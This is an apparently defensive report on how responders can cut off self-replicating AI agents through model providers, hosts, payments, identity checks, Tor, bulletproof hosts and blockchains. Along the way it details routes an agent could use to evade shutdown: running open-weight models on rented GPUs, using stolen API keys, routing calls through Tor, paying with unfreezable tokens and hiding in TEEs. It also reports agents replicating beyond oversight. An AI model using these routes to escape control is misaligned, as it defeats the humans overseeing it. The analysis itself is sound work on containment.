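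An earlier episode with the same kind of persona is more encouraging for providers. In 2025, personas like this spread as ChatGPT users shared the prompts that produced them. OpenAI trained its models not to support the personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The prompts are still online, and some users tried to move their personas to other models, but the results were usually poor likenesses. OpenAI succeeded partly because it alone controlled GPT-4o and no competitor offered to host the personas. These personas also needed people to copy them.

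### How long the providers' advantage will last

One reader of Egg Syntax's essay argued that providers couldn't stop an agent that could switch between them or fall back on an open-weight model.

Egg Syntax answered that few providers mattered for the time being, because in March 2026 only a handful of companies offered models capable of running an agent for long without supervision. If those companies refused to serve an agent, it would have no adequate model to run on. Egg Syntax called this "a very powerful point of intervention" and a major reason to expect that the first self-replicating agents won't do much harm, but agreed that stopping agents becomes much harder once the population is diverse enough. The disagreement is largely about timing, and several estimates now exist of how far behind open-weight models are.

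The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures give different answers:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
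| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, on another combined index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be wider than the general measures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with those on private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a gap of four months would become nearly eight. The comparison is imperfect because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

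Whether open-weight models are now good enough to keep an agent going matters more to a responder than the size of the gap. Another reader of Egg Syntax's essay, who had been running an OpenClaw agent, thought an effective agent needed a model like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Open-weight models would have reached that level in June if they lag by four months, or in October if they lag by eight.

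In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind the rapid growth of Anthropic's business. None of these comparisons measures whether an agent can sustain itself for weeks, but they suggest that by late 2026 an agent no longer needs a model from one of the few leading companies.

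Providers can still cut off some agents that use open-weight models. The best of these models are so large that most people who use them pay a company to run them, and that company can revoke keys too. There are more such companies than there are providers of closed models, and some may be slower to cooperate, but an agent that calls Kimi K3 through one of them still stops when the company refuses its calls. To avoid depending on any provider, an agent has to run a model itself.

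### What it takes to run a model without a provider

The weights have to fit in the machine's memory. For a model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits (half a byte) each, the calculation is

27,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB.

A model of this size is a realistic choice, since Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy of itself in a third of Palisade's runs. However, compressing a model to 4 bits can make it somewhat less capable.

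The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading. For every token, it stores intermediate results in each of its layers. In a typical design for this size, with 64 layers that each store 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes, that comes to

64 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB per token.

The files that OpenClaw loads at the start of a session can run to 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens, which take up 3.9 GB of working memory. This brings the total to about 17.4 GB, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card. If the text grows to 100,000 tokens during a long task, the working memory alone reaches 26 GB and the agent needs a larger card. Some newer models use much less memory per token.

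For larger models, the weights decide what hardware is necessary:

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware needed, with some room for working memory |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One 24 GB graphics card, as in a good gaming computer |
| 122 billion (Qwen3.5-122B) | 61 GB | One 80 GB data-centre card |
| 500 billion | 250 GB | Four 80 GB cards |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight 80 GB cards each |

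A model can also run on an ordinary processor, but usually much more slowly. A standard model has to read all its weights from memory to produce each token. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second can do this about 74 times a second with the 27-billion-parameter model. An ordinary server that reads 50 GB per second can do it fewer than four times. A 500-token reply takes 7 seconds on the card and more than two minutes on the server, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to finish a task.

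Responders still shouldn't rule out servers without graphics cards, because some models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so the same ordinary server could produce up to 33 tokens a second. The server would still need 17.5 GB of memory for the weights and would be slow to read the agent's files at the start of each session.

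Models this small are noticeably weaker than the best ones. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 145, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3, which scored 147. This fits Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year of their release. If that continues, a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 should fit on one card by about February 2027.

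Until then, an agent cut off by every provider has to either use a weaker model or run on a much bigger machine. The cheapest rented servers, with 1 or 2 GB of memory, can't run even the weaker model. A copy of BobClaw on such a server would have to move to a larger one before its last key stopped working.

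## Cutting off money and new accounts

An agent that loses its server or API key can replace either one if it has money and can open a new account. Responders can make takedowns last longer by cutting off the agent's money and preventing it from opening new accounts. How much this helps depends on what the agent costs to run and who pays for it.

### What one agent costs

Take an API-dependent agent that makes 200 inference calls a day. Each call sends about 20,000 tokens, because the model remembers nothing between calls and the framework has to send the identity files and the recent work again every time. Each reply is about 2,000 tokens. That adds up to 4 million tokens in and 0.4 million out per day. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the daily bill is

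4 × $2 + 0.4 × $10 = $12,

or $360 for 30 days. A small server adds about $5.

The assumed prices are ordinary. In late 2025, OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5 were $1.25 and $10 per million input and output tokens, and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were $3 and $15. The same agent would have cost $9 a day on GPT-5 and $18 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forrester puts heavy OpenClaw use at $25 to $50 a day, so a busy agent could cost two to four times as much as this one.

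Other assumptions change the result far more:

| Case | Model, per month | Server, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | $360 | $5 | $365 |
| On a free server | $360 | $0 | $360 |
| Three-quarters of the input is repeated text, which the provider sells at a tenth of the price | $198 | $5 | $203 |
| On a model at a tenth of the price | $36 | $5 | $41 |
| Idle: 48 heartbeats a day, each with 15,000 tokens in and 200 out | $46 | $5 | $51 |
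| Idle, on the cheaper model and a free server | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| With a stolen API key | $0 (the key's owner pays $360) | $5 | $5 |

Free hosting saves a working agent very little, because inference is 99% of its costs. A cheaper model can save much more, although a weaker model may need more calls to do the same work. An agent that carries its own model weights still has to pay for a graphics card to run them. Renting one big enough for a 27-billion-parameter model costs $360 a month, at an assumed 50 cents an hour.

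An agent using a stolen API key has almost no costs of its own, so cutting off its money would do nothing. The best clue is then the bill of the key's owner. If a shop's chatbot normally uses $50 of inference a month and the shop has set a spending limit of $100, the agent uses up the other $50 in about four days. The chatbot then stops working too, which alerts the shop.

Every new copy adds costs. An agent with $1,000 and no income can run for almost three months alone, but ten copies would spend the same money in about eight days. Without outside funding, a population of copies can keep growing only if they earn more than they cost to run.

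### Whether agents can earn their keep

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, found no decisive barrier that would stop agents that had escaped human control from earning money, buying computing power and multiplying. Its example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a supplier or a manager and asks for a payment. METR estimated that agents with 5% of that market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $100 million would cover about 23,000 agents on the $365 budget.

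METR also doubted that authorities could shut such agents down. It expected the agents to get past basic identity checks when buying computing power, and thought they might spread across many groups of machines. After talking to specialists, it concluded that the agents could probably hide most of those groups if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

Both conclusions depend on how capable the agents are. The 5% share shows how much money would be available to agents that were good at fraud, but METR had not measured whether any agent could take that share from the criminals who already have it. METR's scenario also concerned agents that run their own models. An agent that depends on an API can't hide from its model provider in the same way.

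The technical side of METR's scenario looks more realistic now than it did in 2024. Newer models did far better in Palisade's replication tests, and open-weight models have become good enough for much agent work. Frameworks such as OpenClaw have also made the first step cheaper, since an agent no longer needs to buy graphics chips to copy itself.

The evidence that agents can earn money is much weaker. In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, even though people did the physical work. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a rush of attempts in early 2026 to have agents fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many failed and some succeeded, but Egg Syntax found it very hard to tell the successes from hype, partly because advice on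 making money with OpenClaw was itself for sale. A more telling case is Claude Mythos 5, which failed to raise enough money to buy a phone number.

An agent might still be able to get $12 a day. Egg Syntax expects agents to compete well on any task they can do, since they can work for much less than a person. They can also ask for donations, and a copy that earns money can support others that don't. Fraud may pay better than honest work, but its victims call their banks and the police, while nobody has a reason to look for an agent that earns $12 a day by writing product descriptions.

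### Stopping payments

Who can stop a payment depends on how the agent pays:

| Payment | Who can stop it | How fast | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder or the card company | Minutes after a phone call | Credit already bought, and services that send a bill later |
| Account at a cryptocurrency exchange | The exchange | Quickly once it decides, but it may first want evidence or a police request | Coins that have already left the exchange |
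| Stablecoin | The company that issues it | One blockchain transaction once it decides; the decision may take much longer | Other currencies in the same wallet |
| Bitcoin and other tokens without a freeze function | Nobody, until the money reaches a business that can refuse it | Depends on that business | Transfers between wallets |
| Free credit | The host or model provider that gave it | As soon as it closes the account | Free accounts elsewhere |

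Cards are the easiest case. An agent may have its user's card number, or access to a payment service through a browser the user left logged in. If Alice cancels the card that BobClaw uses, new charges fail. But many providers sell credit in advance, and $100 of credit would keep the $12-a-day agent running for another eight days. The provider should therefore revoke the API key first. Cancelling the card then stops the agent from buying another key.

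Cryptocurrency exchanges hold customers' balances and convert them into ordinary money. They can restrict an account themselves when law enforcement contacts them, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from the law firm EMM Legal. An exchange has no control over coins that the agent has moved into its own wallet.

The issuers of some of those coins can freeze them. A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, can stop any wallet address from moving USDT. EMM Legal explains that police often ask for a freeze before they start formal proceedings, and that Tether also acts on sanctions lists and its own monitoring. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion and was working with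 over 340 agencies in 65 countries. According to ForkLog, the analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 wallets that issuers, mostly Tether and its competitor Circle, had blocked by the end of 2025.

These freezes mostly involve sums far larger than an agent needs. The security company BlockSec found that Tether blocked 4,163 addresses holding about $1.26 billion in 2025 (Unlock Blockchain, 2026). That is an average of about $300,000 per address, enough to run the agent in the example for nearly 70 years. A few very large wallets may account for much of the average, but a responder who asks Tether to freeze $365 will still have trouble getting its attention. The request is stronger if the wallet pays for hundreds of copies or contains stolen money.

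Freezes also tend to be final. Tether later destroyed about $698 million of the USDT it froze in 2025 and unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses. The low rate may mean that Tether makes few mistakes, or that owners of wrongly blocked wallets have little chance of getting their money back. An issuer that freezes wallets it suspects agents control should consider the second possibility, because some of those wallets will belong to people like Alice.

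Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it, and agents can create new tokens of their own. Egg Syntax wasn't sure how hard it is to shut down a token completely, and thought agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. But an agent can't use a new token to pay for servers or models until somebody buys it with a currency that a host or model provider accepts. Responders can focus on the exchanges and resellers that handle these trades. This approach fails if the seller of computing power takes cryptocurrency directly without checking who the buyer is, as some decentralised compute networks may.

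Payment records can also help responders find copies. Most blockchains publicly record every transfer, so if one wallet has paid ten hosts, its history may lead to ten servers. Freezing the wallet does not erase that history. Banks and payment companies have similar records for cards. Egg Syntax suggests that these companies work out how to recognise agents among their customers and when to ask for stricter proof of identity.

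### Identity checks for renting a server

Banks have to verify who their customers are, but US cloud companies have no binding duty to do so, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026). A January 2024 proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have created one. The concern behind it was foreign hackers who use American servers for an attack and then quickly rent others, and responders fear an agent will do the same.

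Under the proposal, cloud companies would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It set no minimum size and covered small virtual servers, free trials and resellers, including foreign resellers of American companies' services.

Companies would have had to verify only their foreign customers, though. They could have chosen their own method, with or without documents, as long as it gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would also have needed procedures for when to refuse or close an account if they couldn't verify the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out checks of national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome.

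A host has to know which customers are American before it can decide whom to verify. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argued that hosts would have to demand documents from Americans too. It also objected to long-term storage of data such as card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Both practices would reduce privacy, although the stored data would help a host find other accounts belonging to an agent it had just suspended.

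The proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* tracks it and lists no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the AI order, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, but the older order, which calls for the identity checks, remained in place. A bill from January 2026, Gottheimer's *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would also make cloud companies verify foreign customers, to find out whether certain foreign organisations are training AI models on American machines.

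The US adopted a rule on rented computing in November 2026, but it concerns access to advanced chips by China and certain other countries. It applies above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That is the combined power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $5 server has none. An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), has the same limitation because it recommends a threshold aimed at developing the most advanced models and does not address inference.

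India has a broader rule. Since 2022, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to keep validated names, addresses and phone numbers for their customers, whatever the size of the server. Chinese cloud companies also require real-name registration for servers on the mainland. The EU's Digital Services Act requires identity checks for traders on online marketplaces, but not for people who rent servers.

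If the American proposal of 2024 had become law, it would have caught only some of the ways in which an agent could get one cheap server:

| How the agent gets the server | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| It uses Alice's existing account, and Alice is American | No, the host would not have to verify her |
| It opens an account under an invented American name | Only if the host asks for proof that the customer is American |
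| It opens an account under an invented foreign name | Probably, if the host asks for documents |
| It uses a real person's stolen identity | Perhaps not, and the records would point to the victim |
| It rents from a foreign host | Only if that host resells an American company's servers |
| It breaks into someone else's server | No, since it opens no account |

An identity check at sign-up would not stop the BobClaw case in the first row, because the account and its owner are both real. Limiting how many servers an account can add without the owner's confirmation by phone would help more. Some commenters on an earlier version of the proposal also expected skilled attackers to avoid verification altogether.

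Simple checks can stop an agent that has no human helper. Hosts that require a phone number and a payment card, even for a free server, would probably have stopped Claude Mythos 5. Such checks may become less effective, since some groups already open accounts automatically.

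## Agents on the dark web, on uncooperative hosts and on blockchains

Taking down a server is straightforward when responders can find it and its host cooperates. It is harder when they don't know where the server is, when the host refuses to act, or when there is no single host to ask. Each of these cases leaves different measures available, though people tend to group them together as agents that "can't be shut down". *Personality Self-Replicators* expects shutdown to range from simple to very difficult, and to be hardest for an agent that runs an open-weight model on a decentralised network.

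### What an onion service hides

Tor sends traffic through a series of relays, most of them run by volunteers, and each relay knows only the one before it and the one after it. When someone visits an onion service, the visitor and the server each build a path to the same relay, so neither learns the other's internet address. A responder who finds the site therefore has no address to look up.

The server is still an ordinary machine in a data centre or a home, and somebody pays for it. The addresses of most Tor relays are public, so the host can often see that the server connects to Tor, but not what it sends. Many people use Tor for privacy, so the connection alone is weak evidence of misuse.

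An agent has less use for an onion service than a drug market does, because a market needs customers to find it. A copy of BobClaw that writes product descriptions, for example, needs no public site. It could still make its outgoing calls through Tor. The model provider would then see the address of the last Tor relay instead of the server's, and responders would lose one of their best ways to locate copies.

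The provider can still revoke the API key without knowing where the server is. It could also refuse all calls from Tor, but that would shut out legitimate users such as journalists in countries that censor the internet. Asking accounts that connect through Tor for more proof of identity would be fairer.

Tor is a more serious obstacle with a weight-carrying agent, because responders have to find the machine.

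### How police found hidden markets

Police have been looking for hidden servers for more than a decade, mostly those of drug markets. In November 2014, police in Europe and the United States closed hidden sites in Operation Onymous. Europol, the EU's police agency, first announced that they had seized more than 400 onion services, but later counted 27 separate sites, since one site can have many addresses.

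The largest was Silk Road 2.0. The FBI located its server by May 2014 and had foreign police copy it, but the market stayed open for another five months while investigators built a case against its operator. A US judge later confirmed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had uncovered the internet address of one of the market's staff while studying Tor. The Tor Project fixed a weakness of this kind in July 2014, so the same method may not work again.

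Police found other markets through their operators' ordinary mistakes. The founder of AlphaBay put his personal email address in early welcome messages to users, and Thai police arrested him in July 2017 while he was logged in to the site. Hansa's operators left a development server visible outside Tor, and a security company told the Dutch police about it. The police secretly took control of Hansa and ran it for 27 days, collecting information about users, many of whom had just fled AlphaBay.

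German police began investigating Hydra, a huge Russian-language market, in August 2021 and seized its servers in Germany in April 2022. In June 2025, police took down Archetyp, whose servers were in the Netherlands, and arrested its suspected administrator in Spain.

| Market | How long it was open | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road 2.0 | 1 year | Trade on the surviving markets recovered within about two months |
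| AlphaBay | 2½ years | A former administrator reopened it in 2021; it vanished in 2023 |
| Hydra | About 7 years | Several Russian-language rivals replaced it within months |
| Archetyp | 5 years | Many users moved to a rival, Abacus, which vanished a month later |

Police can evidently find hidden servers, but it may take them years, and they made that effort to find markets that sold drugs worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They would be unlikely to do the same for a single agent that attracts little attention.

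An unsupervised agent is harder to shut down than a dark web drug market in one way and easier in another. It has no administrator who might help police by reusing an old email address or leaving a laptop unlocked. But the drug trade recovered from shutdowns because sellers and customers could move to another market. If police seize a lone agent's server, nobody is left to rebuild the agent, unless it has another copy elsewhere.

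### Hosts that refuse to act

A bulletproof host can operate openly. Public registries show which network addresses it uses, and often which country its machines are in. Criminals pay it extra to ignore complaints, so sending a better report won't help.

Responders can turn instead to the companies that connect the host to the rest of the internet. A well-known example is McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled several large spam networks. In November 2008, its two main network suppliers cut it off after a journalist showed them the evidence. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but returned to its old level within about five months because the spammers had found other hosts.

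This method affects every customer of the host, which is more acceptable when nearly all of them are criminals. It works less well against a host that has many suppliers or rents its connection through a chain of small companies.

Governments can also impose sanctions, which forbid people and companies in their countries from doing business with the host. In 2025, several bulletproof hosts prepared for sanctions or adapted to them:

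| Host | Action in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | The US, the UK and Australia sanctioned it in February | Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline the next day |
| Stark Industries | The EU sanctioned it and its owners in May | It had already begun moving its network to a new brand |
| Aeza | The US sanctioned it in July | It moved addresses to a British front company, which the US and UK sanctioned in November |

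A host that faces only sanctions seems more likely to change its name than to shut down. Sanctions still make it harder for the host to pay suppliers and accept money, and these difficulties add up if governments keep sanctioning each company that replaces it.

Seizing the machines has a more immediate effect. In November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from another bulletproof host, which took thousands of virtual servers offline. Any agent running on one of them would have stopped that day. But the company had come up in more than 80 police investigations since 2022, so an agent that moved there early could have run for three years before the seizure.

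Whether police can seize a machine depends on where it is. Arnold judges that most of the remaining bulletproof hosts keep their machines in Western countries. If so, police can reach more of these hosts than their reputation suggests.

Some bulletproof hosts don't own any machines. RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters, had itself rented servers from ordinary hosting companies in several countries. In January 2026, Microsoft announced that it had disrupted RedVDS through court cases in the US and the UK, with help from European police. When a bulletproof host is only a reseller, the company that owns the machines may be willing to act.

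A slow host can determine whether a population of agents dies out. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that a population persists if copies appear faster than people take them down. This is the same condition as a replication number above 1:

R = average lifetime of a copy ÷ average time between the new copies it makes.

Suppose each copy makes a new one every 5 days. If hosts remove a copy after 2 days on average, R is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 and the population shrinks. At a bulletproof host that leaves copies alone for 60 days, R is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. But if the copies depend on a model provider that cuts each one off after 3 days, R is at most 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, however long the host protects them.

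A bulletproof host may even make an agent easier for its model provider to notice. Very few shops run their chatbots on one, so the provider has more reason to investigate calls from a known bulletproof network than calls from Amazon's cloud. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish lists of these networks, and a provider can automatically check incoming calls against them.

### What "on-chain" can mean

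A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and update under common rules, so no one computer can change it alone. Some blockchains also store programs, called *smart contracts*. When somebody uses a smart contract on a blockchain such as Ethereum, every computer that checks the record runs the same steps to confirm the result.

Removing a smart contract against its owner's will is very difficult. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) gives the example of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In 2016, an attacker drained about a third of its money, a very large sum. After a bitter dispute, most of the network's users agreed to switch to an altered version of the record that returned the money, but a minority refused, and the original version still exists as a separate currency.

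An agent can't practically run its language model this way, though. To produce one token, a standard model with 27 billion parameters has to do about 27 billion multiplications and 27 billion additions. Ethereum charges 5 units of "gas", its measure of computing work, for a multiplication and 3 for an addition. That comes to

27 billion × (5 + 3) = 216 billion units per token.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and at the end of 2025 each block had room for 60 million units. One token needs 216 billion units, so it would fill 3,600 blocks. That would take 12 hours, during which nobody else could use Ethereum. A 500-token reply would take 250 days. These figures leave out storing and reading the weights. Packing several small numbers into each operation might reduce the time, but even a tenfold saving would leave more than an hour per token.

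An agent described as "on-chain" has its model running off the blockchain. The term may mean that the agent's money or instructions are on a blockchain, that a network of nodes runs its program, or that it rents a machine through decentralised compute. In each case, a responder needs to know which physical machines are running the agent.

### Glupteba and its backup on Bitcoin

Glupteba, a *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers), is the best-known case of malware that stored instructions on a blockchain. When Google took action against it in December 2021, its operators were using about a million Windows computers to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

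The computers hijacked by Glupteba received commands from control servers, as in most botnets. When responders take those servers down, the infected computers normally stop receiving commands, but Glupteba's operators had prepared a backup. An infected computer that lost contact searched the Bitcoin blockchain for transactions from certain wallets. Bitcoin lets a sender attach a short note to a payment, and the operators used these notes to publish the encrypted address of a new control server.

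The Glupteba malware ran on victims' computers, and its control servers ran at hosting companies. Only short messages pointing to those servers were on the Bitcoin blockchain. Nobody could delete the messages, but a hosting company could still switch off each server.

Google worked with hosting companies to take down the control servers, closed about 1,200 Google accounts and removed roughly 63 million documents that the operators had used to spread the malware. It also sued two Russian men it believed were in charge. In November 2022, Google reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%.

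By then, Glupteba was already returning. The security company Nozomi Networks found that a new campaign had begun in June 2022, six months after the disruption, and that it used about ten times as many onion services for control as the previous year's campaign. In November 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks saw Glupteba spreading again.

Glupteba's operators probably did more than the blockchain to make it hard to stop. They were still free, still held the keys to the wallets, and could rent new servers and infect new computers. The blockchain gave them a dependable way to reconnect with the computers they hadn't lost.

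The permanent record also helped investigators trace Glupteba's campaigns back several years. Nozomi extracted the encryption keys from malware samples and used them to decode the old messages. Responders who know the wallet can also watch it for a new server address and ask the next host to act as soon as one appears.

An agent's identity files are so small that it could store them on some blockchains, where nobody could delete them. But after a successful takedown, the files are dangerous only if a person or a surviving copy of the agent is there to use them.

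### Programs run by a network of nodes

The Internet Computer is a blockchain designed to run whole web applications. Its programs are called *canisters*. Each runs on a group of machines, or nodes, which belong to independent companies and sit in ordinary data centres. If one node goes offline, the others in the group keep the canister running.

In February 2022, a developer put a playable version of Super Mario 64 on the Internet Computer, and Nintendo sent a copyright takedown notice to one of the companies that ran a node, according to Internet Computer Wiki's *Content Filtering via Boundary Nodes*. A Nintendo bot had traced the game to a data centre with a boundary node, a machine that passes traffic between the public internet and the canisters, according to *Nintendo Incident*, a summary on the network's forum.

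The company couldn't remove the game. It could switch off its own node and lose its payment for running it, but the game would have continued on the other nodes. Its only other option, open to anyone, was to propose that the network delete the canister. Holders of the network's cryptocurrency would then vote on the proposal.

The vote didn't settle much. A participant in the forum thread *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation* recalls that DFINITY, the foundation that developed the network, first abstained, then voted no after someone had removed the game. Participants also worried that a developer could re-upload a deleted program as a new canister.

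The network can therefore switch off a single program if enough voters agree. This is much easier than changing Ethereum's record, as happened with The DAO. A 2022 post in the same thread proposed that the community write an acceptable-use policy and enforce it through votes. If that policy clearly banned unsupervised replicators, voters would not have to argue about the principle while copies spread.

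DFINITY could also filter what visitors reached through its own web addresses. A filter might protect people from a fraudulent page, but the canister behind the page would keep running. Filtering would have very little effect on an agent that mostly makes outgoing calls.

The agent would still have to pay for the canister, which uses up prepaid credit as it runs. When the credit runs out, the network stops the canister and eventually deletes it. If the canister calls a model provider, the provider can also block its access.

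### Rented machines with many owners

Decentralised compute is closer to ordinary hosting. On Akash, one of the better-known networks, customers describe what they want to run and operators bid for the work. The winner runs the customer's program in a *container*, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run. The blockchain records the deal and handles the payment, but the program runs on one operator's machine.

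That operator can end the rental and stop the program. A victim who knows the machine's internet address may find the operator as they would any other host. If the operator refuses to act, its data centre or internet company can cut it off. But the agent can then accept another operator's bid, and no central company can close the agent's account across the whole network.

Operators have wanted better tools for this for years. Akash Network's *Content Moderation Working Group*, which aims to give them control over what runs on their machines, first met in December 2022. *Provider Content Moderation* (Murty, 2024) proposes a shared database of unwanted applications that each operator could adapt to its own rules. The proposal was still a draft when Murty updated it in July 2025, and it was expected to be completed by the end of 2026.

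A shared list would help operators recognise the agent when it moves from one of them to the next, if most operators used it. The list would have to identify the agent by more than its container's name, because thousands of legitimate customers may run OpenClaw in the same standard container.

Some networks also offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. An agent in a TEE can create the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet, and the operator can't see the key. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes such agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them".

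A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents a machine's operator from reading the program running inside it, but the operator can still cut the machine's power or network connection. An agent in a TEE stops when its machine is turned off, like any other agent.

A TEE does make the rest of the response harder, because the operator can't save a readable copy of the agent's memory before shutting it down. Responders may therefore lose the identity files, the API key and the addresses of other copies. If the wallet's key existed only in that machine's memory, switching off the machine could also make the money permanently unrecoverable, including money that belonged to victims.

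The protection isn't perfect either. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires a lot of skill and physical access to the machine, so it is more useful to a police laboratory than to an abuse desk.

### Moltbunker, Automaton and Spore.fun

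Three projects have advertised ways for agents to live without human control. They differ a lot in how much anyone has shown to work.

Moltbunker has the least evidence that it works. A reader of Egg Syntax's essay found no working demonstration and an almost empty website for the company supposedly behind it. Michael Riegler, a security researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, looked into it in early February 2026 and, like Egg Syntax, thought it was probably a scam. He told Science News Explores, in *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*, that he expected its makers to persuade agents to pay for their own survival and then take the money.

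*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests testing whether an agent could open an account on a real version of such a service, pay for it, get itself running there and stay active for a week. A separate test would check whether an agent could build the service. Nobody has reported an agent passing these tests on Moltbunker.

Automaton is software that anyone can download. Its maker, Conway Research, describes it as a self-replicating agent with "No human operator required", which must earn enough to pay for itself or stop existing. But its creator, who goes by Sigil, announces on the same page that he has bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud so that there are "more homes for automatons". An agent running on Conway Cloud therefore depends on servers that a person can switch off.

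Qu and colleagues describe a separate stage of independence in which an agent earns enough to cover its costs but is tied to one host. Shutting down that host stops the agent however much money it has, so to get past this stage it has to set up copies elsewhere. Automaton's code is public, so somebody could run it on other hosts, but that doesn't show that an agent can find and pay for those hosts by itself.

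According to Egg Syntax, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin tried unsuccessfully to explain to Automaton's creator why the project was a bad idea. Responders should therefore expect that some people will release such agents deliberately and may help the agents when they run into trouble.

Spore.fun has gone furthest. The company behind the decentralised compute network Phala launched it in December 2024 as an evolution experiment. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to rent a protected server from Phala. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it missed that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it was supposed to destroy itself.

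Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for four months, examined its blockchain records and interviewed two of its developers. They found that reproduction worked. The original agent had 2 children, the next three generations had 6, 4 and 1 members, and the last agent had no offspring. Dividing each generation's size by the previous one's gives replication numbers of 2, 3, 0.67 and 0.25. By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was alive.

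This collapse happened without any intervention by responders. Trading bots bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which left ordinary buyers with little reason to invest, and the craze faded. The surviving agent still had holdings valued at about $114,000. If it could sell them all at that value, the money would run the $365-a-month agent from the earlier example for 26 years, so waiting for it to run out of money would not have been a practical way to shut it down.

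According to the case study, the developers intervened in the agents' evolution, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". After trading bots wiped out an early generation, the developers rewrote the launch process twice. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent. The models ran on Phala's servers, and only the tokens and payments were on the Solana blockchain.

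Other companies had power over the agents too. X requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its automated connection, and it can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. A suspension could quickly have ended the income of an agent that made its money by attracting attention there. Hu and Rong say that the companies that register web addresses and the exchanges where the tokens trade also have power over the agents.

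The protected hardware didn't shield the agents from outside influence. Everything people wrote to an agent on X went into its memory, and some users repeated an insult until the agent began to use it. A responder can't count on talking an agent into stopping, but may be able to influence one that reads public messages.

Qu and colleagues consider agents like these limited because most depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies. They still argue that central control can affect how common independent agents are but can't prevent them from existing. That may be true, but how common they are matters a great deal to a responder. Ten agents on obscure networks would be a nuisance, while a million would need a lot of hosts, money and computing power, and most of the places that can supply those have owners who can refuse.

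An agent that combines several obstacles is more worrying. If it runs its own open-weight model on machines rented from many operators and pays in a currency that nobody can freeze, responders cannot stop it through a model provider, a single host or a bank. An agent that steals its computing power, like the worm built by Guan and colleagues, also has no provider or rent payments to cut off. Nobody has shown an agent sustaining the rented setup for long, but its parts exist separately.

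### What still works in each case

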